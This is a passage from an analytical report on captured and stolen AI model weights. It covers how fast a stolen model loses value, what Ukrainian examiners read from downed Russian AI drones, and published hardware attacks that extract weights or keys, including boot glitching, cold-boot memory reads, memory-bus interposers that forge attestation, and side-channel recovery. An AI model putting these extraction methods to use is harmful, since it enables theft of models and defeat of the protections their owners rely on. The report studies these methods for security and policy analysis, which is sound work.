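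The number of parts fits the theory less well. The B-29 had a third as many parts as the Gillis give for an aircraft of the 2010s, and Soviet engineers reproduced it in two years. The two counts may not cover the same things, but a threefold difference can hardly explain why stealth fighters have taken decades. Fine tolerances, software and unpredictable materials seem to matter more, as does the condition of the sample. Tupolev had three flyable B-29s, while whoever studied the F-117 had a wing and some debris.

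### What a copy of the weights provides

Someone who obtains a complete, readable weights file does not have to repeat any of Tupolev's work, because digital copying reproduces every bit. With the same code and input, the copy performs the same calculation as the original, apart from small rounding differences between types of chip. A thousand more copies cost almost nothing, whereas each of the 850 Tu-4s had to be built in a factory.

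For an AI model, training takes the place of manufacture, and the owner has already done it. The skill of the people who chose the data and corrected the mistakes has already shaped the weights. Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", a line the Gillis quote in support of their case. A weights file, however, is a written record of everything the model learned. A suitable computer can run it, although no engineer can read it as an explanation.

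For weights, most of the barrier the Gillis describe therefore disappears. The absorptive capacity needed to run a model consists of widely available skills, software and chips. Someone who has the weights does not also need the trainers' know-how, because the weights are the product of it. The Gillis were not writing about such cases. In a later brief for NATO, they say that imitation has become more demanding especially for naval and aerial platforms.

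An adversary could have perfectly copied the F-117's flight-control software, which drew on more than twenty years of work. The aircraft was so unstable that the software had to correct its flight continually, and without those corrections it "could not even taxi straight", as a source quoted by Gilli and Gilli put it. But a copy of the software would have been nearly useless without an aircraft of the same shape.

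Some AI models have a similar limitation. A drone's target-recognition model may have learned from images taken by a particular camera and may send its results to a particular autopilot, so a captor may have to adapt it for a different drone. A large language model takes in text and runs on general-purpose AI chips, so it works about as well for a thief as for its owner.

### What the holder still lacks

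The weights do not include the data used to train them. A model may have memorised some passages, but nobody can recover the whole collection from the file, or the order in which the developers used it. The file also does not record the failed experiments that taught the developers which methods to avoid. The holder can train the captured model further on its own data, which costs far less than starting afresh, but it would need the developers' methods to build a better model from scratch. The Americans were in much the same position when they had warheads containing Fogbank but could not make more of it.

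The people who know those methods still work for the owner and are probably already training the successor. The holder has one version, fixed on the day of the theft. The holder may get some help from the model itself, because a model that writes good code can assist with research. Engineers in Chengdu could not get that kind of help from an aircraft panel when designing the next fighter.

How much a captured model can help is changing quickly. In 2019 the Gillis thought that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition in engineering. By November 2026 the research group Epoch AI was testing six models, including the top two on its own capability index, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. A captured model of that generation could therefore take over part of an experienced team's work but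 not replace the team. Better models are more likely to supply expertise than anything else a holder lacks.

The holder may also lack the software around the model. A company's assistant relies on separate programs to search documents, use other software and keep track of a long task. A drone needs programs that turn a recognised target into a change of course. Competent engineers can write replacements, so this gap mainly delays the holder.

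Computers are a small obstacle or a large one, depending on how much the holder wants to do. If each AI chip has 80 GB of memory, the 1,000 GB of weights in a trillion-parameter model would fill

$$\frac{1000}{80} = 12.5$$

chips, so the holder needs at least 13 just to load the weights, and a few more for the working memory. Epoch AI says that such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, which puts a single running copy at several hundred thousand dollars. Any government can afford that, and so can many criminal groups.

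Running a leading model for millions of users, or as thousands of agents at once, takes a data centre. Epoch AI says that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. A state with too few chips could steal a leading model in an afternoon and still be unable to run it at anything near the owner's scale. This obstacle hardly exists for a small model taken from a drone, because the captured drone already contains a computer that can run it.

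### How fast a captured model loses value

A weights file does not wear out. Its value to the holder falls because other people can get the same performance more cheaply, or get something better. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, estimate how fast this happens. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance, at different dates. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter. Four such quarters leave 0.53⁴, or about 0.08, of the original price, which is a 13-fold fall in a year. After *t* years,

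$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{original price}}{13^{\,t}}$$

One year after a theft, the performance the thief obtained costs 1/13 (about 8 percent) of what it did at the time. After two years, it costs 1/169 (about 0.6 percent). Roodman and Bye compare the two-year drop to the price of a new car falling from $50,000 to $296.

Just after a model first reaches a given score, the price of that score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. A thief who takes a leading model on its release day therefore loses more than the average rate implies. If the rate declines smoothly between those two figures, the price falls by a factor of between 200 and 350 over the two years, compared with 169 at the average rate.

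In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question, roughly 1/725 of the price. Someone who had stolen o3 would still have needed as much computing to run it, while any customer could buy equally good answers for far less. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues on these grounds that freely available models threaten the leading companies less than people suppose, since the companies' new models are both better and cheaper to run at any given level of performance. The same reasoning applies to stolen models.

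Free models also catch up with the leading ones. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less on several measures. If that gap persists, a thief who takes a leading model gains roughly a year over people who wait for a comparable free one.

The F-117 aged far more slowly than language models do. The Air Force flew it from 1983 to 2008, and when one crashed in Serbia, the type had been in service for 16 years and would serve for nine more. A 16-year-old language model would be only of historical interest. Nobody has a price series for stealth comparable to Epoch AI's, so it is impossible to say how many times faster a model loses its value than an aircraft does.

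The 13-fold figure is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that run from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. They also suggest that companies can charge a premium when a level of performance is new, so part of the early fall in price may come from shrinking profit rather than better technology. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) describes the five benchmarks as covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and none of them tests whether a drone can tell a tank from a tractor.

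A government or criminal group that no AI company will serve cannot buy the cheap answers, so a stolen model keeps its value for them until a free one matches it. A falling price also doesn't make a dangerous ability safer. If a model could help someone build a weapon on the day it was stolen, it can give the same help two years later.

The price hardly matters to a captor who wants to counter a model. The captor can search the captured copy for useful weaknesses for as long as the owner keeps the same model, or a closely related one, in service. Replacing the weights every few months keeps that period short, while an army that leaves the same weights in its drones for five years gives a captor up to five years to use what they learn.

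## What examiners have read from downed AI drones

The best public evidence of what a captor can get from a field device comes from the war in Ukraine. Russian drones with onboard AI models come down in Ukrainian cities, some without exploding, and Ukrainian officials publish part of what their examiners find. The fullest account covers a series of test attacks in the summer of 2026 on Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 km from the front.

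### The attack of 6 July 2026

The drones were Molniyas, small fixed-wing aircraft made of foam and plywood. Volunteers made them in garages before the Russian government paid for mass production, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Kateryna Bondar, 2026). The mass-produced versions have simple machine vision. An operator picks the target over a radio link, and if jamming then cuts the link, the onboard computer keeps the drone pointed at the same contrasting shape without identifying what it is.

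Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia began using Zaporizhzhia in May 2026 to test AI drones that choose their own targets. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) recounts a 3 July report by Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, on a Molniya drone that had struck a Ukrainian facility. It carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. On 6 July about six drones flew at Zaporizhzhia together, none of them transmitting. One was heading for a petrol station but failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

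*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), published in The New York Times seven weeks after the attack, reports the examiners' findings. The drones contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells to students, developers and startups for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module from the Zaporizhzhia attack was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images the Russians had loaded for navigation, and code showing which types of targets the drone was trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

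### What the examiners read and what they inferred

The terrain images and the code are the two things officials say they read directly. A drone can navigate without satellite signals by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, which its operators have to load before launch. Anyone who reads those pictures afterwards can see roughly where the drone was meant to fly.

An examiner could learn the drone's targets from the code without interpreting the weights. A recognition model represents a category such as "propane tank" only as a number. Ordinary software around the model typically holds the list of names that match the numbers, and the rules for what the drone should do when it detects each kind of object. An examiner who finds that list can read it like any other text.

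Officials spoke of images and code, but in the published accounts nobody is reported to have extracted the model's weights. The weights were presumably on board, because a drone without a radio link has to carry its whole model. Someone who could read the rest of an unencrypted module could probably have copied them too, unless the crash had damaged that part of the storage. But this is an inference, and nobody has reported a working Ukrainian copy.

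The conclusion that the drones chose their own targets also began as an inference. Ukrainian air defence commanders drew it from the missing antennas and the Nvidia modules, and Kramer writes that further investigation confirmed it. Neither clue is enough by itself. DroneXL points out that a drone with no antenna may be flying to fixed coordinates, though it adds that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson. But a Jetson could be there only to help the drone reach a point someone had chosen on a map, because comparing camera images with stored terrain also takes a good deal of computing.

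The code rules out the purely navigational explanation, since a drone that only flies to a point on a map does not need to recognise propane tanks. This makes the code better evidence than the module, although Bondar told the Times that the module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. However, the public has only the officials' description of the code.

The readable module may have come from a different drone of the same kind as the one that killed three people. The fatal drone exploded, and Meduza notes that its wreckage does not appear in the article. Others in the tests came down largely intact, and the officials showed reporters the debris of two of those. No one saw the fatal drone choose a target, because it hit a wall first. The experts based their view that it was "most likely" targeting the propane tanks on its training and its destination.

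Outsiders have confirmed only some of this. Nvidia identified the modules as Jetson Orins from the newspaper's photographs. Bondar, an outside expert, agrees with the Ukrainian account, but her study draws partly on interviews with Ukrainian military personnel, so her agreement is not wholly independent. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes reviewed the story in November 2026 and found no credible evidence that it was false. Snopes withheld a rating because it lacked primary evidence, such as confirmation from Russian forces. The Ukrainian account is probably right in its main points. The hardware is beyond reasonable doubt, and officials who wanted to exaggerate could have claimed much more than a list of targets and some pictures of the ground.

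### The V2U

Ukrainian examiners had found the same computer a year earlier in the V2U, a Russian attack drone used on the northeastern Sumy front. For the V2U, they published details of the parts first, and the conclusions about the drone's autonomy relied heavily on those parts.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the Russian drone in June 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone had a Jetson Orin mounted on a Chinese Leetop board, a solid-state drive, a laser rangefinder and a Japanese image sensor. The agency said it could search for and select targets by itself. It had only one GPS module, which the agency said "likely" meant that the Russians were giving up on satellite navigation because of jamming. The agency assumed that the drone instead navigated by comparing camera images with stored photographs.

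The V2U also had a mobile network modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator, so a person in Russia could have watched through the camera and steered. CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had such modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have steered them in flight. A person could still have chosen their targets before launch. DroneXL, relaying the Times's reporting, says that on some V2U flights a human picked the objective and the AI handled only the last stretch, so the same parts can evidently support different degrees of autonomy.

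Behaviour in the air is hard to interpret for the same reason. CSIS describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, then attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones selected targets as a group. But V2Us recovered over the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but says this cannot be confirmed with certainty.

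Examiners recovered some software from the V2U. CSIS says that analysis of the software suggests a courier version is in development, and that the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a publicly available model that finds objects in pictures. This somewhat weakens DroneXL's claim that the Zaporizhzhia drones differ from every earlier find of the module because their code was readable, although the public knows much less about the V2U's software than about theirs.

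If the report about YOLOv5 is correct, it shows how much a captor could learn from the structure of a weights file alone. For every possible object in a picture, the model outputs

$$4 + 1 + C$$

numbers. Four give the position and size of a box around the object, one gives the model's confidence that anything is there, and the remaining *C* are scores for the categories it has learned. The standard public version has 80 everyday categories and so produces 85 numbers. A version that someone had retrained on five kinds of target would produce 10. The size of the final layer of weights depends on *C*, so an examiner could count the categories even if the Russians had deleted their names.

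The same report seems to conflict with another statement in the CSIS study, that the V2U recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". YOLOv5 sorts objects into named categories. The study may be describing different versions of the drone, or its informants may have been guessing about part of the system.

Since anyone can download YOLOv5, the Russian developers' own contribution would be the retrained weights, the list of targets and the steering software. For Ukraine, which has its own recognition models, a copy would be more useful for countering the V2U than for building one.

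### Other weapons, with and without the computer

On 12 August 2026 Defence Intelligence of Ukraine announced that it had found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome. The agency's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. Jackson, a lawyer, is right to approve of this caution. He writes that finding a computer in a missile proves only that it was there, and that anyone who wants to show that the missile chose its own target needs to examine the software and the human chain of command behind it.

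Finding no AI computer in a drone can be more conclusive than finding one. Kronshtadt, which makes Russia's large Orion drone, had advertised steady progress towards autonomy since 2021. Ukrainian specialists who took apart downed Orions found many ordinary American components but none of the advanced computing hardware that a drone usually needs to run AI on board. CSIS concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with some automated help. The wreckage could not rule out AI elsewhere in the system, because Kronshtadt had said that much of its AI ran at the operator's workstation, which stays on the ground in Russian hands.

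The most revealing detail about the Lancet, a more expensive Russian attack drone, came from an interview with a Russian operator, who said he could switch on an AI feature called "Ira" for the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, openly describes using in its civilian drones to spot fires, floods and faults in energy installations. The similar name does not prove that the military and civilian programs are the same, but the similarity led her to a detailed description of what the Lancet's software may be able to do.

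### The War and Sanctions database

Ukraine publishes many of its findings on the War and Sanctions website. The site's database of foreign parts in Russian and Iranian weapons had more than 2,000 entries when it launched in December 2023, according to the country's anti-corruption agency (NACP, 2023). Military intelligence now adds to it. A visitor can rotate a 3D model of a drone, zoom in on a circuit board and read the maker's name on each chip, as a writer for DroneXL (2026) did.

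War & Sanctions' *Components in the aggressor`s weapon* listed 4,876 components from 170 weapons on 27 June 2025. By 13 November 2026, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons* listed 6,377 components from 214 weapons, an increase of about 90 components a month.

These totals count entries in a catalogue, and one entry may stand for a module that examiners have seen once or a hundred times. The totals therefore don't show how many weapons Ukraine has captured or how many of them use AI. Jackson found nine entries for Nvidia across seven kinds of weapon, including the V2U, the Lancet, the Monochrome and the Geran-2, a long-range attack drone.

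The database covers physical parts and is meant to cut off their supply. Ukraine uses it to ask governments to ban the re-export of listed goods to Russia, and to ask manufacturers to investigate when their products turn up in wreckage. Its readers need to know who made a chip, which they can learn from a photograph. They don't need the drone's weights or target list, which Ukraine has good reason to keep secret.

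### What the findings make possible

Tracing suppliers is the most visible use of these examinations. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems. Companies based in the United States accounted for 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory, while Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 percent of all the components. The V2U's motors and batteries are Chinese, so the figures for computing parts don't represent a whole drone.

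Markings on a part can narrow the search for a seller. The module in the Monochrome missile dates from March 2025, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling directly to Russia three years earlier, so the module must have reached the missile's makers through a third party. Ukrainian intelligence also published identifying details of two Russian and two Chinese companies involved in the V2U. Jackson calls such a listing a lead, which a court would still have to test.

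Tracing has not stopped the trade. Nvidia says its modules are widely available from resellers and it cannot track each one after the sale. In December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*.

Knowing the target types also helps defenders choose countermeasures. People in Zaporizhzhia already knew that petrol stations were in danger, because Russian drones hit them 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, according to figures that the city's acting mayor gave CNN and DroneXL repeated. Code from a captured computer showed that some drones look for propane tanks by their appearance. Painting or screening a tank might work against these drones, as might putting a dummy tank in an empty field, but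 paint and screens are useless against a drone that flies to fixed coordinates.

The missing antennas also matter to defenders, who can't jam a control link that the drone doesn't have. They have to shoot the drone down, hide the target or confuse the camera. If Ukraine has tested disguises on a copy of the model, it would be foolish to say so, because the Russians could then retrain the model on pictures of the disguises.

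Any such advantage may be short-lived. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes to fix them. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian recognition models also need continual updates from the battlefield as the enemy gets better at evading them. A module recovered in July may hold a model that the Russians have replaced by September. Findings about the hardware and navigation method should stay useful for longer.

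Data recovered from wreckage can also help investigators decide who is responsible for civilian deaths, because a target list records a choice people made before launch.

### Captured Ukrainian drones and changes in design

Russian examiners have had similar opportunities. Charter 97's *AI Enters The Battlefield In Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units use drones that can finish an attack without an operator. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing drones in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Some of these drones must come down where Russian troops can collect them.

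Russia's findings from downed Ukrainian drones are much harder to judge from public statements. Ukraine publishes its teardowns because it wants other governments to tighten sanctions, and it calls its database the only open one of its kind in the world. Russia has no comparable reason to disclose which chips it finds. An army that had discovered how to fool an enemy's recognition model would also gain most by keeping it secret, so Ukraine's greater openness about components is a poor guide to which side knows more.

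It is equally hard to show that either side has redesigned a drone because the enemy captured one. Russia had removed the modem from its V2U drone by October 2025, after Ukraine revealed in June that the drone used a Ukrainian SIM card. The disclosure may have prompted the change, but Ukraine's ability to jam the connection was reason enough to remove the modem, and CSIS does not attribute the change to the disclosure.

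The Zaporizhzhia drones suggest that fear of capture had little influence on at least one design. By July 2026 the Russians had known for thirteen months that Ukraine was taking their Jetson modules apart, yet they still sent modules with unencrypted storage over a Ukrainian city. Encryption could have left the examiners with little more to reason from than a camera, a computer and the lack of an antenna. The developers may have been in a hurry, or may not have expected an experimental drone to survive its warhead. They may also have thought the contents not worth protecting, because the stored pictures showed ground the Ukrainians already knew and the Russians could change the target list before the next wave.

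## Getting weights out of a captured device that protects them

Ukrainian examiners could read the Zaporizhzhia module because its storage was unencrypted. If the Russians had encrypted it, the examiners' success would have depended on whether the module still worked, because encryption that is close to perfect on a dead circuit board may fail quickly on a working one.

Weights pass through four states in a device that protects them. While the power is off, they are encrypted in storage. When the device starts, it decrypts them into working memory. They then travel over the wiring between chips to a processor, which uses them in its calculations. Designers protect each state differently, and several of their protections assume that an attacker has no physical access to the hardware.

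### Stored weights and their key

App developers were slow to protect the models they shipped. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) analysed 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and American app markets. Of those that used machine learning on the phone, 41 percent left their models unprotected. Many others used weak protection, such as reusing the same encrypted model in several apps. The researchers could easily recover even encrypted models.

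If the encryption is sound, it is far easier for a captor to find the key, or to read the weights after the device has decrypted them, than to guess the key. A 256-bit key, a common modern length, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. A captor who tried a billion billion per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

A drone that starts up without human help has to carry the key that decrypts its weights, whereas a laptop's owner can type in a password. Designers can keep the key inside the processor, where ordinary software cannot read it. Someone who removes the storage chip and connects it to another computer then gets only encrypted data.

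The processor may still decrypt the files for any software it runs, including a captor's. Verified start-up is meant to keep a captor's software from running. A small program built permanently into the chip checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running. This protection assumes that a captor cannot make the chip skip a check or find a mistake in the permanent program, but researchers have done both.

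The computer behind Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, is a good test because it was designed to keep its weights secret from whoever owns the car. The fourth generation, from 2023, encrypts its storage and verifies its software at start-up. It downloads its weights in encrypted form and decrypts them only in memory reserved for its neural-network processor. In *Glitching AP4*, the slides of a talk, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report that they got their own software past the start-up check by making the chip malfunction for an instant. On the one chip they measured, this worked 292 times in 60,083 attempts over half an hour, or about once every six seconds.

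According to the slides, the researchers could extract the key that encrypts the weights. The slides show no decrypted weights, though someone with the key and the encrypted file could presumably produce them. The chip's root keys "seem to be safe". The weight key was exposed because it passed in readable form through a processor's memory, and the researchers advise designers to keep keys inside the dedicated encryption circuit whenever possible. The extraction required a working board that the researchers could restart tens of thousands of times.

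An earlier version of the attack had already worked on Autopilot. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, lists a 2023 talk whose speakers extracted code, user data and the unique key that the computer used to identify itself to Tesla. Kühnapfel and colleagues found no new defence against their method in Tesla's next generation of hardware.

A mistake in the permanent program is worse for the owner, because no update can correct it. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, the Chaos Computer Club's description of a December 2025 talk, reports such a mistake in every Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip used in older Autopilot computers. The speaker gained full control of the chip while trying to rescue a type of augmented-reality headset whose maker had shut down the activation servers. An army whose drones contained such a chip would have to replace the hardware or accept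 that anyone who captured a working drone could run their own software on it.

### Weights in working memory

Ordinary processors cannot calculate with encrypted weights, so the device has to decrypt them first. Encryption at rest therefore doesn't protect weights already in working memory. Switching the device off normally protects them, because this memory loses its contents soon after the power fails. But cold slows the loss, which can then take several minutes.

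In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) exploited this on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, connected to an Intel device that speeds up AI models. Using equipment that cost less than $10, they chilled the memory while the model was loading, restarted the computer and read what remained. Intel's model encryption didn't protect the weights because the computer had already decrypted the model. In 100 trials on each of six small image-recognition models, they recovered the structure every time and the weights with an error rate of 0.04 percent. The copies lost at most 0.5 percent of the originals' accuracy.

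The result depended heavily on temperature. The researchers recovered 99.96 percent of the data at −30 °C, 99 percent at −20 °C and only 62 percent at −10 °C. If these percentages count bits, and errors strike bits independently, the chance that a 32-bit weight survives without any error is

$$p^{32}$$

where *p* is the share of bits recovered. That gives 98.7 percent at −30 °C and 72 percent at −20 °C, but about one in four million at −10 °C. A drone that has been lying in a field since yesterday has nothing useful left in its working memory, whatever the weather.

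A damaged copy can still be useful. With an error rate of 1 percent, some recovered models lost 70 percent of their accuracy. Won and colleagues usually reduced the loss to about a tenth or less through distillation, training the damaged copy on the original model's answers. They needed a working original to produce those answers, so this repair is not possible with a wreck. A cleaner copy was already good enough for finding ways to counter the original, since about 98 percent of the doctored images that fooled the original also fooled the copy.

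Designers can have the device clear its memory each time it starts, though the researchers warn that a skilled attacker might disable this. Intel recommended running sensitive models in a protected area of the processor, but cheap computers may not have one. The study is five years old and used small models, but it is still the best demonstration in this report of a whole model being extracted from a device that encrypted it.

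### Traffic between a server's chips

A server can also encrypt its working memory. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it on return, so the wires between them never carry readable data. This is part of confidential computing, which Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes as a promise that data will stay private on remote servers that users do not control. The company that runs the server is not supposed to be able to read the data.

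In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat this protection. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the traffic. The device cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and worked on servers with DDR5, the memory in current Intel and AMD machines. Intel (2025) describes the technique as using a dictionary that matches encrypted text to plain text. The researchers obtained secret keys, in some cases from fully updated machines.

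The key a server uses for attestation matters especially for AI weights. In attestation, the server sends a model's owner a signed statement that its protections are on, before the owner sends the model. Someone who has extracted the signing key can forge that statement. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could use such keys to run AI workloads without protection on Nvidia processors that were supposed to have it. An owner who trusted the forged statement would send the weights to the attacker. The attack therefore yields keys first, and weights only if the machine already has them or the owner is still willing to send them.

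AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigations. Intel also replied that such attacks are out of scope. Excluding them is reasonable for a product meant to protect customers from curious administrators in a guarded building. The product offers much less protection to a ministry if an enemy captures its server room while the machines are still running.

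The result does not transfer directly to drones. Small computers often have their memory soldered beside the processor or stacked on top of it, which leaves less room to insert anything. Many also do not encrypt their memory, so a captor who can reach it can read it without keys.

### What a calculation gives away

A processor's power draw and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles. Such physical traces are called side channels. Cryptographers have used them since the 1990s to extract keys from smart cards, and the same statistical methods can be applied to weights.

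The method works because a neural network adds up its products one at a time. If *x* is an input and *w* the weight that multiplies it, the running total after step *j* is

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

If the examiner knows the inputs and the previous total, the only unknown is the weight *w*ⱼ. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, and a 16-bit weight has about 35,000 in the range that trained networks mostly use. Each value should produce a slightly different pattern of emissions, and the examiner looks for the value whose pattern best fits the recordings. Everything else on the chip adds noise, so the device may have to repeat the calculation millions of times.

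Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to do this on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI, in *BarraCUDA* (2023). They targeted two of Nvidia's small Jetson computers, both running EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with millions of parameters. Ten days of recordings from the older Jetson Nano let them recover 9,564 parameters in the first two layers, less than half a percent of the network. One day of recordings from the Jetson Orin Nano, which is closely related to the modules in the Russian drones, let them recover 316 parameters in one layer. They stopped there because each running total in the next layer depended on four weights at once, which would have meant testing 2³² combinations, or about 4 billion.

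The researchers had an open, working device, knew the structure of the network and practised on an identical device first. They also knew the inputs, and for 8-bit weights they had to choose those inputs. Won and colleagues estimated that the equipment for earlier attacks of this type cost $10,000 to $100,000.

Once the recordings were ready, each 16-bit weight took about six minutes of computing. At that rate a million weights would take one machine more than 11 years, but a thousand machines could finish in about four days. *BarraCUDA* therefore concluded that its authors lacked the resources for a full extraction but that a well-funded company or a state would have them.

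Three of them later contributed to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which simulated the attack on complete, trained networks and found that the number of recordings needed grew exponentially with depth. The group had originally expected deeper layers to need no more recordings than shallow ones. With no noise, 5,000 recordings were enough for a working copy of an eight-layer network. For ResNet-18, a common network with 21 layers to extract, 200,000 were not enough, and the computing had already cost more than $5,000. In the same noise-free setting, fewer than ten recordings reveal the key of AES, a standard encryption method.

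Two properties of neural networks explain most of the difference. A network that sorts pictures into a few categories discards information along the way, so the numbers in its deeper layers vary less from one picture to the next, leaving the examiner less to compare. Rounding also hides small contributions. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the next number after 8 is 8.0078. If the running total is 8 and the next product is 0.003, the result rounds back to 8. The examiner can't work out the weight from that total, because several other values would have given the same result.

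With realistic noise, the attack failed to recover most of the first two layers of a trained network. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise level by reproducing the *BarraCUDA* setting, which used random weights and supplied the correct earlier values at each step, and there they recovered 85.8 percent of the first layer. When they switched to a trained network and made the attack rely on its own earlier estimates, errors included, they recovered 33.9 percent of the first layer and 1.74 percent of the second, even with more than 12 million recordings. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from a small device in this way.

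This is strong evidence against the simple interpretation of *BarraCUDA*, but it comes from simulation and covers only 16-bit weights. The study suggests that models using whole numbers may be easier to attack but did not test any. Field devices often use 8-bit whole numbers, so rounding may protect a captured drone less well.

Attacks on such models are improving. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano. The network used 8-bit weights and ran on the specialised circuits that modern AI software tends to use. The attack needed 300,000 recordings or fewer on average, while *BarraCUDA* had needed up to 3 million on the same type of computer. The researchers still had to control the inputs, and they call extracting a full model a challenging problem.

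The same team put an antenna a metre away from a desktop graphics card, with glass in between, while the card ran a published language model with about a billion weights. In each of three parts of the model, they assumed the first seven weights were known and tried to find the eighth. After 2 million recordings, the correct values ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. *Kraken* describes this as proof that the card's emissions carry information about the weights, but says that exploiting it is not yet practical.

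Recovering a model's structure is much easier than recovering its weights. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) used emissions from a Google Edge TPU, a small chip for running AI models, to determine the type, size and other settings of each layer, working from the first layer to the last. NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* gives the accuracy as 99.91 percent and says the researchers had "effectively made a copy of the AI model". The quotation overstates the result, because the settings listed in *TPUXtract* do not include the weights, and a network with the right structure cannot recognise anything until it is trained. But *BarraCUDA* and similar attacks assume that the attacker already knows the structure, which the *TPUXtract* method can provide.

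### When part of a model is enough

A captor may not need every weight. In noise-free tests, Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and trained the rest from scratch. The more layers they had, the fewer labelled pictures they needed to match the original, and the more often images designed to fool their copy also fooled the original. An army with plenty of its own pictures of tanks could make up for many of the missing weights this way. But the benefit depends on recovering the early layers correctly, which Qaiss and colleagues could not do at realistic noise levels.

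Weights are easiest for a captor to recover when the model is a public one with a small private addition. Developers often adapt a published language model with a technique called LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. *Kraken* notes that an attacker can download the published model and needs to extract only the extra weights. Ordinary retraining, which may be how the V2U's developers adapted YOLOv5, can change every weight, so it doesn't offer this shortcut.

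A running device can leak more than its weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) looks for users' questions and the model's answers in the emissions of a small device running a language model. These could be more valuable than the model to a captor interested in a headquarters' plans.

### A wreck, an intact device and a running one

All of these hardware attacks began with a working device. A drone that has exploded against a wall may be burnt and has no power, so its working memory is blank and there is no calculation to record. The storage chip keeps its contents without power and may survive, but if the only key was in a processor that broke in the crash, the examiner must guess among 10⁷⁷ values. Good encryption at rest can therefore protect the weights in a wreck almost completely, though it would have done little for the Raspberry Pi.

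Examiners also cannot always combine the parts that survive from two wrecks. If every drone has its own key, an undamaged processor from one will not decrypt the storage of another. But if the owner uses a single key for the whole fleet, a captor who extracts it once can decrypt every storage chip they have collected.

Laboratory researchers have other advantages over a captor besides an undamaged device. They choose the model, often a small one, and can check each recovered weight against the true value. They also know which software is running and can give it any input. A captor has to work out most of this, perhaps from a board with melted connectors.

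A captor has some advantages over a university group. A state can assign more people and computers to the job, and it can buy the same commercial module and practise on it for months. In a long war it also gets many attempts, because drones of the same batch usually carry the same weights. Destroying most of the drones therefore does not protect the weights if one is captured intact.

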